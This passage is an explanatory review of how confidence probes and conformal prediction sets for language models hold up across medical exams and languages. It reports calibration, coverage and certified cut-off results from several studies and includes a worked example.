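| Patient's language | 0.047 |
| Internet slang | 0.079 |
| Clinical note | 0.144 |
| New specialties | 0.031 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The three changes of style caused an average drop of about 0.10. For the specialty test, the researchers trained separate probes on seven specialties and tested them on eight others. They also compared questions about common and rare diseases. For every model and style, the probes ranked answers about rare diseases at least as well as those about common ones, but the comparison included only 38 questions on rare diseases, found by a keyword search.

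Probes trained on MedQA and tested on MedMCQA had AUROCs ranging from 0.520 for Gemma-2-2B, which is close to chance, to 0.603 for Llama-3-8B. Probes trained on MedMCQA did little better on MedQA, averaging 0.607.

To see whether the form of the questions was responsible, Claude rewrote 100 short MedMCQA questions as patient cases in the style of MedQA, keeping the right answer and the wrong option the same. For example, a question about what to do next for a bite mark on a forearm became a case about a 28-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department two hours after a fight. The longer form made almost no difference, with an average AUROC of 0.559 on the patient cases and 0.561 on the original questions. The sample is small, but the MMLU results support the same conclusion. The probes did better on MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, which average 11 words, than on its professional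 medicine questions, which average 111.

Mishra and colleagues rule out other causes and conclude that the fall probably comes from how MedMCQA's questions were constructed, most plausibly from their wrong options. They acknowledge that they didn't test this directly.

Claude's rewriting could explain part of the fall. The researchers trained the probes on Claude's versions of the MedQA questions and answers but kept the original wording of the 500 MedMCQA questions. Claude tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones, so word count alone gave an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on its versions, compared with 0.52 on the original MedMCQA. When the researchers trained and tested probes on MedQA's original options, the average AUROC was 0.653 instead of 0.775. When Claude rewrote both the questions and answers for 100 MedMCQA items, the MedQA probes scored 0.727, a fall of about 0.05.

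The researchers treat that 0.727 as an upper limit, because the rewritten questions resemble the training data in style as well. They also argue that answer length can't affect their comparisons because they built the inputs for every condition in the same way, but that isn't true of the comparison with MedMCQA in its original wording. A fairer comparison would train the probes on original MedQA text and test them on original MedMCQA text. If they still scored 0.56 on MedMCQA, the fall would be about 0.09, less than half the reported figure. Rewriting is less likely to explain why the probes did worse on MedMCQA than on MMLU, because the paper doesn't describe any rewriting of the MMLU questions either.

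The tests of the probes' calibration used only MedQA and varied only the style. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities, reduced the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135. Some of the remaining error may be noise, because each figure comes from about 100 question-and-answer pairs. With so few pairs, even a perfectly calibrated probe could have an ECE of about 0.1 if its scores were spread over all ten bins.

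Changing the style also changed the best cut-off. For Llama-3-8B, the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on slang. These values are imprecise, since the researchers chose each one on only 200 pairs and many of the probe's scores were very close to 0 or 1. Using 0.5 everywhere would have lowered the accuracy of Llama's probe by between 2.5 and 5.5 percentage points. For Gemma-3-4B, however, the figures for clinical notes imply that a cut-off of 0.5 accepted only 11 of the 100 right answers. If rewording can affect cut-offs this much within one exam, it would be risky to assume that a probe's cut-off will hold on another.

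The most confident mistakes of Llama's probe are further evidence that adjusting the scale isn't enough. On a question about p-values in statistics, the probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which made the probe less certain but still left the wrong answer far above the right one. The probe was also confident in an explanation of a 62-year-old's hand pain that fit rheumatoid arthritis, but the patient had osteoarthritis. It also rejected some right answers that contained a negation, such as one saying that the drug bromocriptine was "not likely" to be causing a patient's symptoms.

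### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction, which returns a set of options instead of one answer, can guarantee how often the set contains the right option without requiring calibrated probabilities. The version that Mariya used, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Take $m$ calibration questions with known answers. For each one, subtract the probability of the right option from 1. The result is high when the model gave the right option little probability.
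2. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, such as 0.2. Sort the results from lowest to highest and find the one at position $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose probability is at least $1-q$.

Suppose the model gave the right options on nine calibration questions probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. With $\alpha=0.2$, the method uses the eighth-lowest value of one minus the probability, because $10\times0.8=8$. That value is $1-0.30=0.70$, so the method keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If a new question has option probabilities of 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two options.

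The guarantee follows from ranking the new question together with the nine others by the probability the model gives the right option. If the ten questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new question is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight with the highest probabilities, in which case the set includes its right option. This holds for both good and bad models, but a bad model needs larger sets.

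If the new question comes from a different exam, the ten ranks are no longer equally likely. On a harder exam, the model will tend to give the right option a lower probability, so the new question will more often rank near the bottom. If the right option reaches 0.30 on only 65% of the target exam's questions, the sets will contain the right answer 65% of the time instead of 80%. Adding more calibration questions from the source exam would only give a more precise estimate of a cut-off that is wrong for the target exam. On an easier exam, the guarantee would still hold, but the sets would be larger than necessary.

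### Coverage in the English and Arabic study

In conformal prediction, coverage means the share of questions whose prediction set contains the right answer, not the share a model chooses to answer. Mariya tested 24 combinations of model, dataset, target rate and type of probability, and average coverage was within 0.006 of the target in all of them. But the calibration and test questions were always drawn at random from the same dataset, which made them exchangeable by design. The result therefore confirms that the method was working properly, but it is not evidence of whether coverage would hold on a different exam.

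The size of the sets is more informative. These are the results for a 90% target after temperature scaling:

| Model | Dataset | Average share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MedMCQA | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| | MedAraBench | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais-adapted-7B | MedMCQA | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| | MedAraBench | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

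Random selection would have to keep 90% of the options to reach the same coverage. Jais's Arabic sets kept 89%, so using its probabilities was almost no better than choosing at random. Mariya also reports that Kumar and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to multiple-choice questions and found uncertainty closely tied to accuracy in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

The 90% is an average over all questions, and coverage was well below it for some groups. Qwen's coverage was 81% on the 74 microbiology questions in MedMCQA and 78% on the 128 Arabic surgery questions. The surgery figure is too low to be plausibly due to chance. An exam with a larger share of such subjects would have lower overall coverage, even if the questions within each subject stayed the same. Sets with a single option, which a reader would be most tempted to trust, contained the right answer only 87% of the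 time on MedMCQA and 78% on the Arabic questions.

We can roughly estimate how Qwen's MedMCQA cut-off would perform on the Arabic questions. Without temperature scaling, Qwen's sets for 90% coverage on MedMCQA averaged 2.51 options. On the Arabic questions, sets of about that size (2.62 options) had 80% coverage. If the MedMCQA cut-off produced Arabic sets averaging about two and a half options, coverage would be close to 80%, so about 20% of the sets would leave out the right answer instead of the intended 10%. Qwen's raw confidence was slightly lower in Arabic, which would make the sets a little larger and the shortfall a little smaller. Mariya could check this estimate with the saved option scores.

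### What labels from the target can buy

A developer can restore the guarantee by labelling some questions from the target exam. *Adapt or Calibrate?*, by Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), measures how well this works, but on questions about medical images rather than text exams. The study tested five open general-purpose models on three datasets: SLAKE (X-rays and other scans), PATH-VQA (pathology images) and GMAI-MMBench (many kinds of medical image).

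Without labels, a developer has to pick a cut-off in advance and can't check whether it works. The researchers tried a cut-off of 0.8 with two confidence probes trained on everyday photographs. In 12 of the 28 cases where this cut-off accepted any answers, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong, and nothing in the unlabelled data showed which cases those would be.

When labels are available, the obvious method is to choose the lowest cut-off at which no more than 20% of accepted answers are wrong. This often fails on new questions, because a cut-off that barely meets the limit on one sample can easily break it on another. Across all of Khanmohammadi and colleagues' experiments with different numbers of labels, cut-offs chosen this way led to more than 20% error on the test questions in 409 of 778 cases.

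A certified cut-off includes a margin for chance. With a 20% limit on errors, a cut-off fails if 15 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, because the true error rate could plausibly be above 20%, but it passes if 150 of 1,000 are wrong, because the larger sample makes a true rate that high very unlikely. The researchers tried 100 cut-offs, used a stricter margin to allow for the number of attempts, and kept the lowest one that passed. This gives at least a 95% chance that the error rate stays within the limit on new questions of the same kind. In the same experiments, the error rate with certified cut-offs exceeded the limit in 1 of 210 cases, where it was 20.3%.

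Far fewer answers pass with this margin. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions and a probe called BICR, one certified cut-off for all five models accepted 6.8% of the answers. When the researchers used half of those labels to retrain the probe and the other half to set the cut-off, this rose to 37.6%. On PATH-VQA, no confidence measure had a certified cut-off without retraining. With 2,500 labels, the retrained BICR probe could accept 11.4% of the answers.

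Retraining helped because it improved the ranking, but the probe may have partly learned which kinds of question the models usually get right. A classifier given only the text and category of each SLAKE question, not the image or the answer, had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.695 for the BICR probe before retraining. Knowing which kinds of question the models get right helps on the dataset that supplied the labels but might not help on another.

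For a single accurate model, retraining the probe can waste labels. With 500 SLAKE labels, Qwen3-VL-8B could answer 48.7% of the questions when all the labels went into setting the cut-off, but only 5.1% when half went into retraining. LLaVA-NeXT-13B, which was right on fewer than half of the SLAKE questions, had no certified cut-off under either plan, even with 1,000 labels. Stricter error limits mostly produced no certified cut-off either. With a 10% limit, the main experiments produced none for the five models together on any dataset.

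The guarantee is also limited to questions about images already in the labelled set, because SLAKE has about 12 questions per image and the labelled and test questions share images. When the researchers required the guarantee to hold for new images, the retrained probe's coverage fell from 37.6% to 30.6%, and the original probe's fell to zero.

For text exams, these results are a reason to distrust any cut-off that a developer hasn't checked on the target exam. The percentages probably don't carry over, though. The probes were moved from everyday photographs to medical scans, which may be a bigger change than moving between two medical exams. Most questions in SLAKE and PATH-VQA also have no list of options, so another language model judged whether each answer was right. The study also didn't test whether a cut-off certified on one medical dataset holds on another.

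The error rates that Mariya measured allow a rough calculation for text. Suppose a developer decides in advance to accept only the most confident fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, and labels 500 MedMCQA questions. About 100 answers would be accepted and about 10 of those would be wrong, so the developer could be 95% confident that the true error rate among accepted answers was below about 16%. On the Arabic questions, 35.4% of the answers in the top fifth were wrong. Labelling more questions would make the estimate of that rate more precise, but lowering it would require a better confidence measure or a more accurate model.
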